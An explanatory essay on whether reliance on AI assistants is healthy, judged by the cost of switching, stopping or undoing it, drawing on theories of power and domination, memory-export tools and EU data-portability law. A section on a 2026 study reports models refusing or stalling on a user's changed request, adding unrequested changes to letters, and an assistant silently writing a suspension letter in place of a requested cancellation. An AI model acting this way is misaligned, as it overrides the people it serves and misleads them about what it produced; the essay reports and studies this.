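# Reversibility and exit as a test for healthy reliance on AI assistants

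## What the test asks and why people propose it

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that responds to requests in ordinary language. People use assistants to draft letters, write software, translate or make sense of a diagnosis, and some turn to them for company. People rely on an assistant when they regularly use it for something they would otherwise do themselves, get from other people or go without. Most of this reliance is as unremarkable as relying on an accountant or a washing machine. Some is more worrying, as when a student can no longer start an essay alone or a man stops ringing his friends because the assistant is always there.

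The amount of use does not show whether reliance on an AI assistant is healthy. A blind person who has an assistant describe photographs and street signs all day may gain a great deal and lose nothing, while someone who consults one for five minutes before every decision may be in trouble. One proposal is therefore to consider what would happen if the use ended, and to call reliance healthy if the user could stop and manage without the assistant. People already reason this way about an evening drink, a loan or a bad job, and the arguments behind the test come mostly from older writing about employers, husbands and monopolies.

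### Switching, stopping and undoing

The phrase "could stop" runs together questions that need separate answers. One is whether the user could switch, which means leaving one assistant for another. Another is whether the user could stop in the strict sense, and go without any AI assistant for the purpose in question. There is also the question of whether the user could undo the reliance and get back to the position they were in before it began. (Reversibility is the degree to which undoing is possible. Exit covers both switching and stopping.)

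In an invented case, a woman runs a small guesthouse on the Portuguese coast, and about half her guests write to her in German. She used to answer with her school German and help from a neighbour who had worked in Cologne, but for three years an assistant has written her replies. She can easily switch, because several assistants write good German and she would lose only some accumulated context, meaning what the assistant holds about her from past use, such as her house rules and her usual way of signing off. She can also stop, with some grumbling, though she would write short, clumsy replies with a dictionary and lose a few bookings. She can't undo the reliance, because her German has gone rusty and the neighbour has moved to Braga.

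Someone attached to one companion character may find that no rival will do, yet get by without any companion after the first bad weeks. A programmer may change assistants every month but be unable to work for a day without one. These differences matter in practice because the easiest of these questions to answer is also the least demanding. A company can point to an export button and half a dozen competitors and truthfully claim that its customers are free to leave. This means they can switch assistants, but it doesn't show how they would fare without one.

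"Manage" is also vague. It has to mean staying above some minimum, such as keeping the guesthouse open or getting through the week without a crisis, because if it meant doing as well as with the assistant, only people who gained nothing from it would pass. Sensible people may disagree about where to set that minimum.

Reversibility compares a person with their own past, so it leaves out whatever they would have learned in the meantime. Suppose a boy starts using an assistant for every French exercise at fourteen, stops at eighteen, and knows exactly as much French as he did when he started. By the definition just given, he has completely undone his reliance, even though he has missed four years of learning French. For children, this missed learning may be a larger loss than any decline in the skills they already had.

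### What leaving costs

Exit cost is everything a person loses by leaving: money, time, results, relationships, and the distress of it. Suppose all of that could go on one scale, in euros a month. (It can't, quite. Nobody knows what to charge for a lonely evening. But the sums are useful anyway.) Here are invented figures for the guesthouse owner:

- v = 30, the value to her of the present assistant
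- a = 10, the value of her best fallback now, a fallback being the person, service, tool or skill she would turn to without the assistant
- a0 = 15, the value of her fallback before the reliance began
- m = 8, the least she can manage on

Stopping for twelve months costs her 12(v − a) = 12 × 20 = 240. That total has two parts:

12(v − a) = 12(v − a0) + 12(a0 − a) = 180 + 60

The 180 is the benefit she would give up by leaving the assistant, compared with what she had three years ago. The 60 is how much worse her fallback is now than it was then. Her present fallback of 10 is above the 8 she needs, so she can manage, but it is below the 15 she started with, so she has not kept full reversibility.

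The assistant did not necessarily cause all of the 60-point loss. If the neighbour's help accounted for 3 of the 5 points she has lost each month, then 36 of the 60 would have gone anyway when the neighbour moved, and only 24 come from the German she let slide. The figure is also right only if her fallback stays at 10 for the whole year, and she might recover some of it with practice. If it climbed steadily back to 15 over the twelve months, she would lose about 30 points in total and end the year where she started.

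The split matters more than the total, as a few variations show. All the figures are invented, and m stays at 8.

| User | v | a0 | a | Cost of stopping for 12 months | Benefit forgone | Ground lost | Manages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesthouse owner | 30 | 15 | 10 | 240 | 180 | 60 | yes |
| Same, with a better assistant | 50 | 15 | 10 | 480 | 420 | 60 | yes |
| Same, with a weaker fallback | 30 | 15 | 7 | 276 | 180 | 96 | no |
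| Poor assistant, fallback nearly gone | 12 | 15 | 4 | 96 | −36 | 132 | no |

When the assistant improves from 30 to 50, the exit cost doubles, even though nothing in her life outside the assistant has changed, including what she can fall back on. A high exit cost may mean only that the assistant is good, as a short-sighted person would pay a lot to keep their glasses. With the weaker fallback, the total rises by only 36, but she drops below the floor and can no longer manage.

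The user in the last row has the lowest exit cost of the four but is in the worst position. The assistant is worth less to her than the fallback she used to have, so relying on it has left her worse off, but she is trapped because she would still lose by stopping. She probably started with a good assistant that became worse or more expensive after her old fallback had deteriorated. Anyone who ranked these four users by total exit cost would worry about her least.

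### The argument from power

If most of the 240 comes from losing something good, it might be sensible to keep the assistant. Even so, the oldest reason to care about how hard it is to leave is that a person who can't leave without serious loss is in someone else's power.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave this thought a form that is easy to apply. Emerson, a sociologist, made the dependence of one party on another turn on two quantities. It rises with how much the first party has invested in goals that the second helps it reach, and it falls with how easily the first could reach those goals some other way, counting what the other ways would cost. A home builder depends heavily on a lender if he badly wants the house and nobody else will lend. Emerson then set the power of A over B equal to the dependence of B on A:

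P(A over B) = D(B on A)

He used "power" to mean the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, so A can have power without ever making a demand.

Emerson specified only the directions and left the exact function to experiment, but the guesthouse figures suggest a rough measure. The owner's provider could raise its price or let the German get worse by up to 20 a month before she would do better to stop using it, so 20 is the resistance it could overcome. Suppose a rival assistant would be worth 27 to her (another invented figure). If the one-off cost of switching is negligible, she would leave once things got worse by more than 3. The rival has cut the provider's power over her from 20 to 3 without her doing anything.

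Being able to switch assistants therefore limits one company's power over her, while being able to stop using them limits the industry's. In Emerson's scheme a party can be a group as well as a person. If all the assistant companies are treated as one group, a rival assistant is no longer an alternative outside the relationship. The industry's power over her is then 20, and a better dictionary would reduce it more than another competitor would. The 20 gives the same leverage whether it comes from an excellent assistant or a fallback that has deteriorated, which is awkward for anyone who hoped a good product would excuse being hard to leave. It puts her in a weak position even if nobody has done anything wrong.

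The company also depends on the guesthouse owner for her subscription, but it has many other subscribers. Emerson listed four changes that reduce such an imbalance. The weaker party can come to want the thing less, or can find other sources of it. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker, or can lose its own alternatives, as happens when the weaker parties band together. A user acting alone can make only the first two changes. Emerson distinguished all four from what he called cost reduction, where the weaker party changes her values so that giving in hurts less. For example, the guesthouse owner may grow to like the chirpy tone her letters have had since the last update. She would then be happier but just as exposed to the next update.

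The economist Albert Hirschman was more interested in how a failing organisation finds out that it is failing than in what a provider could do to one customer. *Exit Left* (Taylor, 2017), a political theorist's case for making it easier to leave, quotes the definitions from his *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is when members or customers leave, so that revenue drops and managers have to look for the fault, while voice is when they stay and complain. If the managers then fix the fault, the people who stayed benefit too.

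Hirschman thought that exit and voice could also pull against each other, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained best. In his example, the keenest parents at a deteriorating state school move their children to private schools, and the state school loses the people most likely to fight for it. Complaint works better, though, when the complainer might leave, so Hirschman wrote that "the threat of exit must be credible, particularly when it most counts". Taylor argues from schools and marriages that as leaving gets easier, the most vulnerable people may at first become less secure, because the better-placed leave and take their complaints with them. Their security rises again only when leaving is easy enough for them as well. This bears on the heaviest users of AI assistants, though extending the pattern to software is a guess. If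 it does extend, an export tool that only confident, technically able customers can use might do the others some harm.

Republican political philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the American party) go further and treat having a lot to lose by leaving as part of what makes a person unfree. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over you. The more a person would lose by leaving, or believes she would lose, the more dependent she is, even if she is able to leave. In an earlier article that Taylor quotes, Lovett argued that a perfect market would have no domination, because people could come and go at no cost and so nobody would depend on anybody.

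Lovett's definition of domination requires more than a high exit cost. The other party must also hold arbitrary power, roughly power that nothing effectively constrains. It is debatable whether the makers of AI assistants hold such power. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the owners of social media feeds and advertising systems do, since they can shape what people do and believe while users have hardly any means of holding them to account. He also discusses an objection from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that an algorithm has no will and so cannot dominate anyone. That seems right about the program, but it doesn't apply to the program's owner, and Sparks and Jayaram themselves worry about systems that merely pass on the will of their creators. The maker of an assistant can change its price, its manner, its refusals and what it remembers, often without asking anyone. Laws,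 contracts and bad publicity limit this power, so it is partial. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that domination comes in degrees and does not require total power.

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive the republican tradition, sets a high standard for whether being able to leave makes someone free. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) identifies freedom with not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". The usual example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any moment. Someone can also interfere without dominating. In one of Pettit's examples, a drinker gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice. When the friend refuses to hand it over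 that night, he does not dominate the drinker, because he is following the drinker's own instructions.

Taylor questions whether the instructions are needed. If many people offered to keep keys, at various prices and with varying strictness, and the drinker could drop any who proved careless or unwilling, keepers would learn from his choices what he wanted and have good reason to provide it. The example fits AI assistants rather well, since a student may want an assistant that refuses to write her essay. It also challenges the view that leaving should always be easy. The drinker asked for a day's notice because he wanted leaving to be hard, and the arrangement would be worthless if he could dismiss his keeper and get the key back within minutes.

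Taylor says he agrees with Pettit on theory and differs on institutions, though they differ little on jobs. Pettit has written that a worker's most effective protection is being able to quit and live on an unconditional basic wage from the state. Elsewhere, Pettit relies mainly on political means, such as elections, protest, courts and divided powers, and he denies that the freedom to move away can restrain a state. Taylor would rather make leaving easier through money, information and competition. He would keep regulation and compulsory consultation for exceptional cases, because he thinks whoever enforces them also acquires arbitrary power.

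Nien-hê Hsieh, another writer on workplace freedom, objects that the trouble of finding a new job and the risk of poverty will keep many workers where they are, so they need a way to dissent without quitting. Taylor concedes that the right to leave will not be enough everywhere, and gives the example of Butte, Montana, where one copper company dominated the labour market. Hsieh's objection also has some force for AI assistants. The users who would find it hardest to leave benefit least from a right to leave, and a say in how the assistant changes might be worth more to them.

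### Leaving one master for another

A slave who could choose a new owner every January would probably live better than one who could not, but he would still be a slave. Socialists made a similar complaint about wage labor, arguing that workers who can quit any employer but must work for one of them are only choosing a master. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Pettit found it clear why socialists spoke of wage slaves when the employers in a district could jointly blacklist a worker who displeased them and unemployment meant destitution.

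The guesthouse owner who moves from one company's assistant to another's is in a milder version of this position. Her new provider can also change its price and terms when it likes. If every assistant on the market keeps her letters or flatters her, switching doesn't solve that problem. Her ability to switch therefore looks like poor evidence that she is free.

The reply is that the option to move can protect her even if she never uses it. Pettit's definition of domination, which both Taylor and Hamilton cite, requires a capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will". An employer who will lose his workers if he mistreats them cannot mistreat them with impunity. Taylor points out that exit may lie "off the equilibrium path", a term from game theory, meaning that the threat to leave is credible, so the stronger party gives way and nobody ever leaves. The story of the slave is a little misleading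 here, because his owner can treat him as he likes for eleven months of the year. If the slave could leave on any day, without penalty, for any of a hundred owners or for none, it would be hard to say in what sense anyone owned him.

That reply holds only under the conditions Taylor states: the law must allow people to leave, they must have the means to do so, and their leaving must hurt the party that might abuse them. The law rarely stops users of AI assistants from leaving, and their means vary. The third condition is doubtful, because one cancelled subscription barely hurts the company, and a customer on a free plan may cost it more than she brings in. The prospect of many users leaving for the same reason does restrain the company, so each user's protection depends on how many others share her complaint. A company whose assistant suddenly writes bad German will lose thousands of customers,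 but it may never notice if a change makes the assistant slightly worse for a few lonely people who talk to it late at night.

Rivals can also agree not to compete. Taylor gives the example of Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe, which secretly agreed not to recruit one another's staff. Their engineers were free to resign, but several of their most likely new employers had promised not to approach them. Even without a conspiracy, if customers enjoy flattery in the short run, companies that compete for them will keep supplying it, and being free to switch will not help.

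So a credible threat to switch limits how much worse than its rivals any one provider can be, but it has little effect on the faults that the rivals share. To protect against those, a user needs to be able to stop using assistants altogether, which a fallback that still works makes possible. The republicans' favourite remedy for workers, an unconditional basic income, similarly lets them leave the labour market. In both cases, being able to leave improves a person's bargaining position even if they never do.

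### Insurance, and changes of mind

Some reasons for caring about exit have nothing to do with power. Providers can retire products, close accounts or go bankrupt without meaning any harm, so keeping a way to live without the assistant is a kind of insurance.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance (another invented figure) that the guesthouse owner will lose all use of an assistant for a year. Her expected loss is a tenth of 240 euros, or 24. Had she kept her fallback at its old level of 15, the expected loss would be 18, and hardly anyone would keep up their German to save 6 euros. But people insure their houses because a fire would ruin them, not because of the average loss. If her fallback fell below 8, a year without the assistant would close the guesthouse, so she has a strong reason to stay above that level. The insurance argument therefore supports the requirement that she be able to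 manage without the assistant, but it gives almost no support to the requirement that she be able to get back to where she began. A second assistant would also serve as insurance, as long as the problem is with one company and not with her internet connection.

The remaining reason for caring about exit, and the one most directly about reversibility, is that the user's own plans change. The guesthouse owner may sell up and look for work in Munich, fall in love with a man from Hamburg, or get tired of not quite knowing what her own letters say. If her German would come back in a few months, she can still act on any of these changes. Otherwise, three years of relying on the assistant have limited her options without her ever deciding to limit them, even if the company behaves perfectly and the service never fails.

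The argument that reliance is unhealthy when it permanently closes off options is too broad. Emigrating, having children and training as a surgeon also do this, and people don't generally consider them unhealthy for that reason. Some cases may be worrying because the person didn't notice they were losing options, or would have objected if they had. Whether someone would approve of their own reliance after thinking it over (reflective endorsement) is a separate question from whether they could stop. A more modest version of the argument still holds, which is that people should be careful not to accidentally lose abilities that serve many different plans. Writing a language and keeping up a friendship are such abilities, but folding a road map probably isn't.

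## Measuring the cost of switching to another assistant

The option of moving to a rival protects the guesthouse owner only if she could realistically use it. The switching cost is the one-off part of the exit cost that comes with changing assistants. It has five parts: fees and contracts, relearning, connected tools and files, accumulated context, and attachment to a particular model. A user can calculate some of these to the nearest euro but can only guess at others.

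### Fees, relearning and connected tools

Fees are the easiest part of the cost to measure, and for most people they are zero. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed American users and found that 32% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan, against 18% of Gemini's. Someone who pays monthly loses at most the rest of the month by leaving. For someone on an annual plan, the cost of leaving is the rival's fee for the months already paid for, less any refund. With five months left, no refund and a rival charging 20 a month, that is 100. The prepaid money itself doesn't count, because it was spent whether the customer stays or leaves. Some people don't choose their plan themselves. Most of the 28% of Copilot users on a paid plan had it through an employer or a school.

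Relearning time is how long a user needs with a new assistant to get results as good as before. In *The Memory Wars*, an essay on the politics of AI memory, Brcic (2025) lists it among the ways to measure a switching cost, along with lost productivity, attachment, and whether memory makes users stay longer. A user can roughly estimate it by timing ten routine jobs with the old assistant, doing similar jobs with the new one until the times match, and adding up the extra minutes. For letters and recipes the total is probably small, since the main assistants all take typed requests in ordinary language. A programmer who has tuned pages of instructions to one model's quirks will lose more time. Anyone who already uses the new assistant for something else has already done some of the relearning.

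For connected tools and files, the user lists everything that would stop working, such as a calendar link or a weekly report that the assistant compiles, then notes what the rival offers instead and estimates the hours needed to set it up again. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* is a useful starting point because it lists what does not transfer even between two accounts at the same company: subscriptions, settings, custom instructions, memories, files, access to shared workspaces, and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. For a firm whose own software sends requests to one company's model, this part can outweigh all the others.

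### Attachment to a particular model

Some users like one model's manner, and some grieve when a company withdraws it, which can happen at any time, even to people who never tried to leave. A blind comparison separates liking from quality. A friend puts the same ten requests to both assistants and shows the user the answers without labels. If the user no longer prefers the old assistant, the preference was habit or attachment. If the user still picks it, it is better for that purpose. The user would feel that loss every month after switching, so it should be counted in the value of the assistant and not in the one-time burden of switching.

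A test that hides the assistant's name doesn't work for AI companions, because people value their shared past with a companion and hiding the name takes that away. Researchers can only ask how much someone would want to be paid to spend a month with a different companion, and people answer such hypothetical questions badly.

A choice experiment does somewhat better, because it makes people trade one thing against another. Zou showed each respondent six pairs of imaginary subscription plans. The plans differed in price and in three other ways: whether staff read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers carried sponsored content. She then fitted a model in which the appeal of a plan is a weighted sum of its features:

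appeal = b₁ × (human review) + b₂ × (training) + b₃ × (sponsored answers) + b₄ × (price) + chance

Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives its value in dollars a month. People valued avoiding human review at $11.20, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and avoiding training at $2.97. Because nobody had to buy the plans they chose, the ranking is more trustworthy than the amounts. Zou did not ask what people would pay to keep their history, but a researcher could add it as a fourth feature and estimate its value in the same way.

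### How accumulated context builds up

The context an assistant holds about a user has grown in stages. OpenAI dates ChatGPT's saved memories to 2024. In 2025 it added a process called dreaming, which reviews past chats in the background and extracts what seems useful. By 2026 this process was in its third version. Saved memories are a list of facts, many of which the user asked ChatGPT to keep. Dreaming produces something closer to an impression of the user, which ChatGPT updates over time.

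OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources that ChatGPT's memory uses: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and, depending on the plan and country, connected apps such as Gmail. Users have different controls for each.

| Part of the context in ChatGPT | Can the user see it? | Can the user take it away? | Can the user delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | Yes, in full | Yes, as a download, except on business plans | Yes, though memories saved from them remain |
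| Saved memories | Yes, as a list | By copying the text | Yes, though old chats still mention the facts |
| What ChatGPT draws from past chats | In a summary that may leave things out | Only what ChatGPT writes out when asked | Yes, by turning the feature off; OpenAI then schedules deletion within 30 days |
| Connected apps | At the source | The user already has the originals | The user can disconnect the app, but past chats that used it remain |

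Deleting one fact can therefore take several steps. Suppose the guesthouse owner told ChatGPT about a guest who never paid and now wants that information deleted. She has to remove the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned the guest, and any trace in the memory summary, her files and connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the guest up but doesn't delete the original source. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

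The information users can see is also incomplete. OpenAI says the memory summary can omit details, and the list of sources that sometimes appears under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Users therefore can't rely on either to learn everything they would lose by leaving.

Users can estimate how much time an assistant's stored context saves them. ChatGPT lets a user open a temporary chat with personalisation off, so that it draws on no memories or custom instructions. If a guesthouse owner puts the same ten guest enquiries to an ordinary chat and to an unpersonalised one, and times how long she spends correcting each set of replies, the difference is roughly what her context saves her. She can do this without leaving ChatGPT or deleting anything.

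Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's account of power to this kind of record. Two people who fall out have both forgotten most of what they said, but a company whose assistant logs everything can quote a customer's conversations back to her in a dispute, and she can't do the same. Dorri and Zwick propose that letting people see and delete the logs would reduce the harm. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test it. An export file would solve part of the problem, because a user who has downloaded her conversations has the same text as the company, though not the company's conclusions about her.

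### When a switch pays for itself

Suppose a new rival is worth 35 a month to the guesthouse owner, 5 more than her present assistant. She pays by the month, has no connected tools and feels no loyalty to the old one, so her only switching cost is context. Rebuilding it means explaining the house rules, the prices and her usual way of signing off, and going through her correspondence with the regulars. If that takes 10 hours and she values her time at 20 an hour, the arithmetic is:

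months until switching pays = one-off cost ÷ monthly gain = (10 × 20) ÷ 5 = 40

If an import tool cuts the work to one hour of copying and checking, the cost falls to 20 and the move pays for itself after 4 months.

In practice she would never recover the 200, because companies release new models several times a year and she has no reason to expect the rival's lead of 5 to last forty months. If it lasted one year, she would gain 60 and spend 200. So she would be right to stay with the worse product, and so would everyone in her position, even though they would all be better off had they started with the rival.

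The switching cost also lets her current provider get worse without losing her. If switching were free, the provider could get worse by only 3 a month before she would do better with the weaker rival, which is worth 27 to her. If switching costs 200 and she looks two years ahead, the provider can get worse by 3 + 200/24, or a little over 11 a month. With the import tool, which cuts the switching cost to 20, that amount falls to 3 + 20/24, or just under 4.

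Economists studied switching costs long before AI assistants existed. Zou cites two surveys, Paul Klemperer's from 1995 and a 2007 handbook chapter by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, for the conclusion that switching costs weaken competition and entrench existing firms. In the simplest version of the theory, which covers two years, suppose serving a customer costs any company 100 a year and switching costs the customer 60. In the second year, the customer's current company can charge up to 160, because switching would mean paying a rival 100 plus the switching cost of 60. Companies know this in advance, so they compete for the customer in the first year and the price falls to 40. The customer pays 200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

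On that account, a cheap or free plan may make up in advance for the higher price charged later, so the customer breaks even. But this depends on whether companies compete hard for new customers and collect the extra 60 as money. If a company instead puts adverts in the answers or spends less on quality, the customer can lose more than the company gains. Zou's respondents valued answers without sponsored content at about $6.46 a month. Treating dollars as euros, a user who moved to escape adverts would need 31 months to recover a switching cost of 200, or about three months to recover a cost of 20.

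If a company sells the same product to new and existing customers, the existing customers have some protection, because treating them badly also puts off new ones. That protection weakens once most people have chosen an assistant.

### How locked in users are now

Zou's survey is the best evidence on how much people move between assistants. In June 2026, she recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people answer questionnaires for pay, and kept the 1,999 who had used an assistant in the past month. She weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users in the population. Zou works at Profound, a company that sells businesses information on how they appear in AI answers. Profound doesn't make an assistant, but it has a commercial interest in how people choose them.

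Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named more than one when Zou asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, including coding, personal advice and companionship. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Gemini for 25%.

Users could be staying with an assistant because it suits them best or because moving is a nuisance, and Zou acknowledges that the survey can't separate the two. Her respondents gave moderate ratings to habit and switching cost as reasons for staying. On a five-point scale, people who mainly used Claude gave habit the lowest rating of any group, at 3.3, and people who mainly used Gemini gave switching cost the lowest, at 2.9. Even these scores are near the middle of the scale, so both reasons matter somewhat to most users, but neither seems overwhelming.

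Brcic goes much further, arguing that memory is the most powerful lock-in yet created, stronger than that of business software, whose customers already dread moving their data and retraining their staff. He reasons that an assistant becomes more valuable the longer a person uses it, that this value grows faster than the amount of information it holds about them, and that nobody else can copy that value. Changing assistants would then feel like "a cognitive amputation". His one piece of evidence is that, for his harder tasks, he found himself preferring the assistant with which he had the longest history. He also says that the growth in value still needs to be measured.

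Zou's figures fit badly with the strong version of this claim. People who felt that leaving would mean losing part of their own minds would be unlikely to split their work between two assistants, as 43% do. But she did not ask how much context each person had built up, and the heaviest users of memory may be among the 57% who use one assistant for everything. The value of memory also may not grow faster than the amount stored, since the first page of facts about the guesthouse probably saves its owner more time than the twentieth. A company could test whether memory makes people less likely to leave by turning it on for a random half of new users and comparing how often each half leaves. No company has publicly reported doing this.

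### What a user can take along

Switching assistants has become easier since Brcic wrote in 2025. Users can now download their past conversations or copy the assistant's memory.

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* explains that users request an export in the settings and wait up to seven days for a download link, which expires after 24 hours. The ZIP file contains their complete conversations in a format that other programs can read, along with a viewer for searching them. Customers on business plans have to ask whoever runs the account for the export. OpenAI says that uploading the conversations to another ChatGPT account adds them to one new chat as a reference document and does not restore the old chats to the sidebar.

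Google now offers more than that to people switching from other assistants. In March 2026 it announced in *Make the switch* that people could bring their history to Gemini and "seamlessly pick up right where you left off". According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini accepts the ZIP file from ChatGPT or Claude, up to 5 gigabytes at a time, and adds the old conversations to the user's chat list, where they can be continued. A person can therefore bring more of their ChatGPT history into Gemini than into a second ChatGPT account. Companies have a commercial reason to make it easier to switch to their own products.

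Moving the memory is cruder. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the user a long prompt to paste into the old assistant, asking it to list everything it has stored or learned about them, word for word where possible. The user copies the answer into Claude, which saves the main points. Google's method is almost the same. The user must have had memory switched on, and Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* advises anyone who has just enabled it in ChatGPT to wait a few hours first.

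This takes minutes, so an hour is a fair guess for the guesthouse owner. But the old assistant writes the list, and it may leave something out. The request ends by asking whether the list is complete, but the same model answers, and the user has nothing to check it against. More can be lost when Claude imports the list. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, so a person who mostly talks about her divorce will lose more than one who mostly talks about spreadsheets. Users can add the missing facts by hand.

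The surest method needs no tool. The guesthouse owner could keep her house rules, prices and standing instructions in her own file and paste it into whichever assistant she is using. It would then take her almost no effort to switch from any company's assistant to another's.

### What European law requires

The companies offer these tools by choice and could withdraw them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to some of the same things. Under Article 20, people can obtain the personal data they have given a company "in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" (quoted in Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*) and pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly, where technically feasible.

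The article makes no exception for AI. It covers data that a company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract, which will include most of what someone types into an assistant they have signed up for. It is less clear what counts as data the person has "provided". In joint guidelines of 2017, Europe's data-protection authorities included data that a company observes as someone uses a service, such as a search history, but excluded what the company then infers. On that reading, the guesthouse owner has a right to take her conversations and the facts she asked the assistant to remember, but not what the company has inferred about her from them. A memory that the assistant saved without being asked could count as either observed or inferred.

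Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, including data they didn't supply, so she can ask to see the inferences too. But it doesn't oblige the company to provide them in a form a rival could use.

The Digital Markets Act imposes stronger portability requirements on fewer companies. Article 6(9) requires the largest platforms, which the Act calls gatekeepers, to give users and any third party they authorise free and effective portability, including continuous, real-time access, for data that users provide or generate through their activity. This would be a large change for assistants, because a rival could receive a user's conversations as they happened and be ready to take over whenever she chose. It is arguable whether "generated" data includes inferences, since they come from the company's analysis as much as from the user's activity.

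The more pressing doubt is whether Article 6(9) applies to AI assistants at all. The Act can cover virtual assistants, which it defines as software that handles requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls devices. A chatbot connected to someone's email seems to fit. But the duties apply only to services the European Commission has designated, and its first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistant. Anyone relying on Article 6(9) would need to check the current list.

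Both laws also regulate only the company a person is leaving, so neither requires the new company to do anything with the file. As of April 2026, Google did not offer its import feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so people in the places with the strongest right to take their data out had no built-in way to import it into Gemini. Wang and colleagues add that platforms have the incentive and the means to do the minimum that portability rules require.

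### More personal data in one place

Making context portable also makes it easier to combine data from several services. Wang and colleagues tested how much combining data helps with 15 volunteers, who downloaded their own records from Amazon, Google and other services. An AI agent had to pick out the things each person would buy on Amazon in the next three months from a list that also contained 40 decoys. Using Amazon data alone, it put at least one real purchase in its top five in 86.6% of 351 trials. Adding Google searches and YouTube history raised the figure to 90.0%, a small but statistically reliable gain.

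Wang and colleagues welcome this because people can combine their own data and get better service than any single platform could give them. The volunteers kept their raw files on their own computers and removed identifying details before the agent processed them. An import tool instead sends the unedited history to the new company. Google says it saves imported chats and uses them to improve its services, including by training its models. The old company keeps its copy until the user deletes it, so a user who forgets to do so leaves the record with both companies.

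Users can limit how much personal information they transfer. Anthropic suggests editing its request to leave out anything sensitive, and a list of memories is short enough to read before pasting. Hardly anyone will read through three years of conversations. For most people, the list is better to move because it keeps most of the convenience and reveals much less about their lives.

### Changing course without leaving

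Some people want to keep their assistant but use it differently, and the accumulated context may make this harder. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies what happens when a user's instruction contradicts what came before. It calls it "relational schema lock-in" when an assistant puts its picture of the user ahead of the instruction.

In one experiment, six models each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive about a senior engineer he had removed. The executive then changed direction and asked for a letter to match, such as one offering the engineer his job back. The models wrote the letter in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. Most of the refusals were soft, with the model asking the executive to explain himself first. When five of the models received the same requests with no history, they complied all 130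 times. Of the 197 letters, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

Yang then tested how this affects people, using 360 participants and scripted replies instead of a live model. Each participant worked with the assistant on a letter supporting an investment, later decided to pull out, and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them. Forty-five of the 60 (75%) sent it. Seven sent a real cancellation, compared with 53 of the 60 people whose assistant wrote the cancellation they asked for. The people given the altered letter did not feel any more strongly than the others that the assistant had tried to change their minds.

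Some of the 45 may have been content with a suspension. Afterwards, 34 said they wanted to suspend, while the other 11 still wanted to cancel and had sent a letter that didn't. Among those who got the right letter, 43% also ended up preferring to suspend. The money was imaginary, and participants could ask for changes to the letter but could not edit it themselves. The history in these experiments was all in one long conversation. Yang thinks it plausible that memories stored across months of separate chats have the same effect, but has not shown it.

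If an assistant gives too much weight to its records of a user, this matters most when the user is trying to rely on it less. Suppose a guesthouse owner has had an assistant write her German letters for three years. She now wants to regain her German, so she tells it to correct her drafts and stop writing the letters for her. Its records suggest that she wants finished letters, so it might keep "correcting" each draft until none of her own sentences are left. A fluent German speaker would notice, but she may not, because her German has declined while she relied on the assistant.

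She can edit the stored memories, or do her German in chats that don't use them. Moving to a rival would also help, but only if she doesn't bring her old habits with her. Anthropic's request to the old assistant covers all the instructions and preferences it has on file, so a perfect import would carry those habits over. Someone who switches in order to change would do better to skip part of those 10 hours of rebuilding.

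## Checking whether people and services remain to turn to

A user can keep every skill they ever had and still lose the ability to stop, because a fallback often consists of other people. The guesthouse owner's fallback is worth 10 a month to her. Suppose most of that comes from the town's tourist office, where a clerk who speaks German will check a letter or ring a guest. If the office closes that desk, her fallback drops from 10 to 2, and stopping for twelve months costs her

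12 × (30 − 2) = 336

instead of 240. More importantly, 2 is below the 8 she needs. She could manage without an assistant before the desk closed and now she can't, although her German, her habits and her use of the assistant have not changed. The power that the assistant companies have over her as a group has grown from 20 a month to 28.

### Asking other people less

For many purposes, the alternative to an AI assistant is a friend or colleague. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 office workers short descriptions of tasks, some done with AI and some without, and asked whether they would value, seek and use a named colleague's feedback. Their ratings averaged 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale for tasks done with AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and too small to distinguish from chance for tasks where the worker mainly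 wanted reassurance. One participant said they would still value a colleague's help but would "need it less".

These results are about what people intended to do in imaginary tasks, and a difference of a quarter of a point leaves most people still willing to ask colleagues. Colleagues who get fewer questions may drift apart and become harder to approach later, but this is only a guess. People were about 0.3 points more willing to ask when the AI tool was in a workspace that colleagues could see, so how a firm sets up its tools may matter as much as whether it has them.

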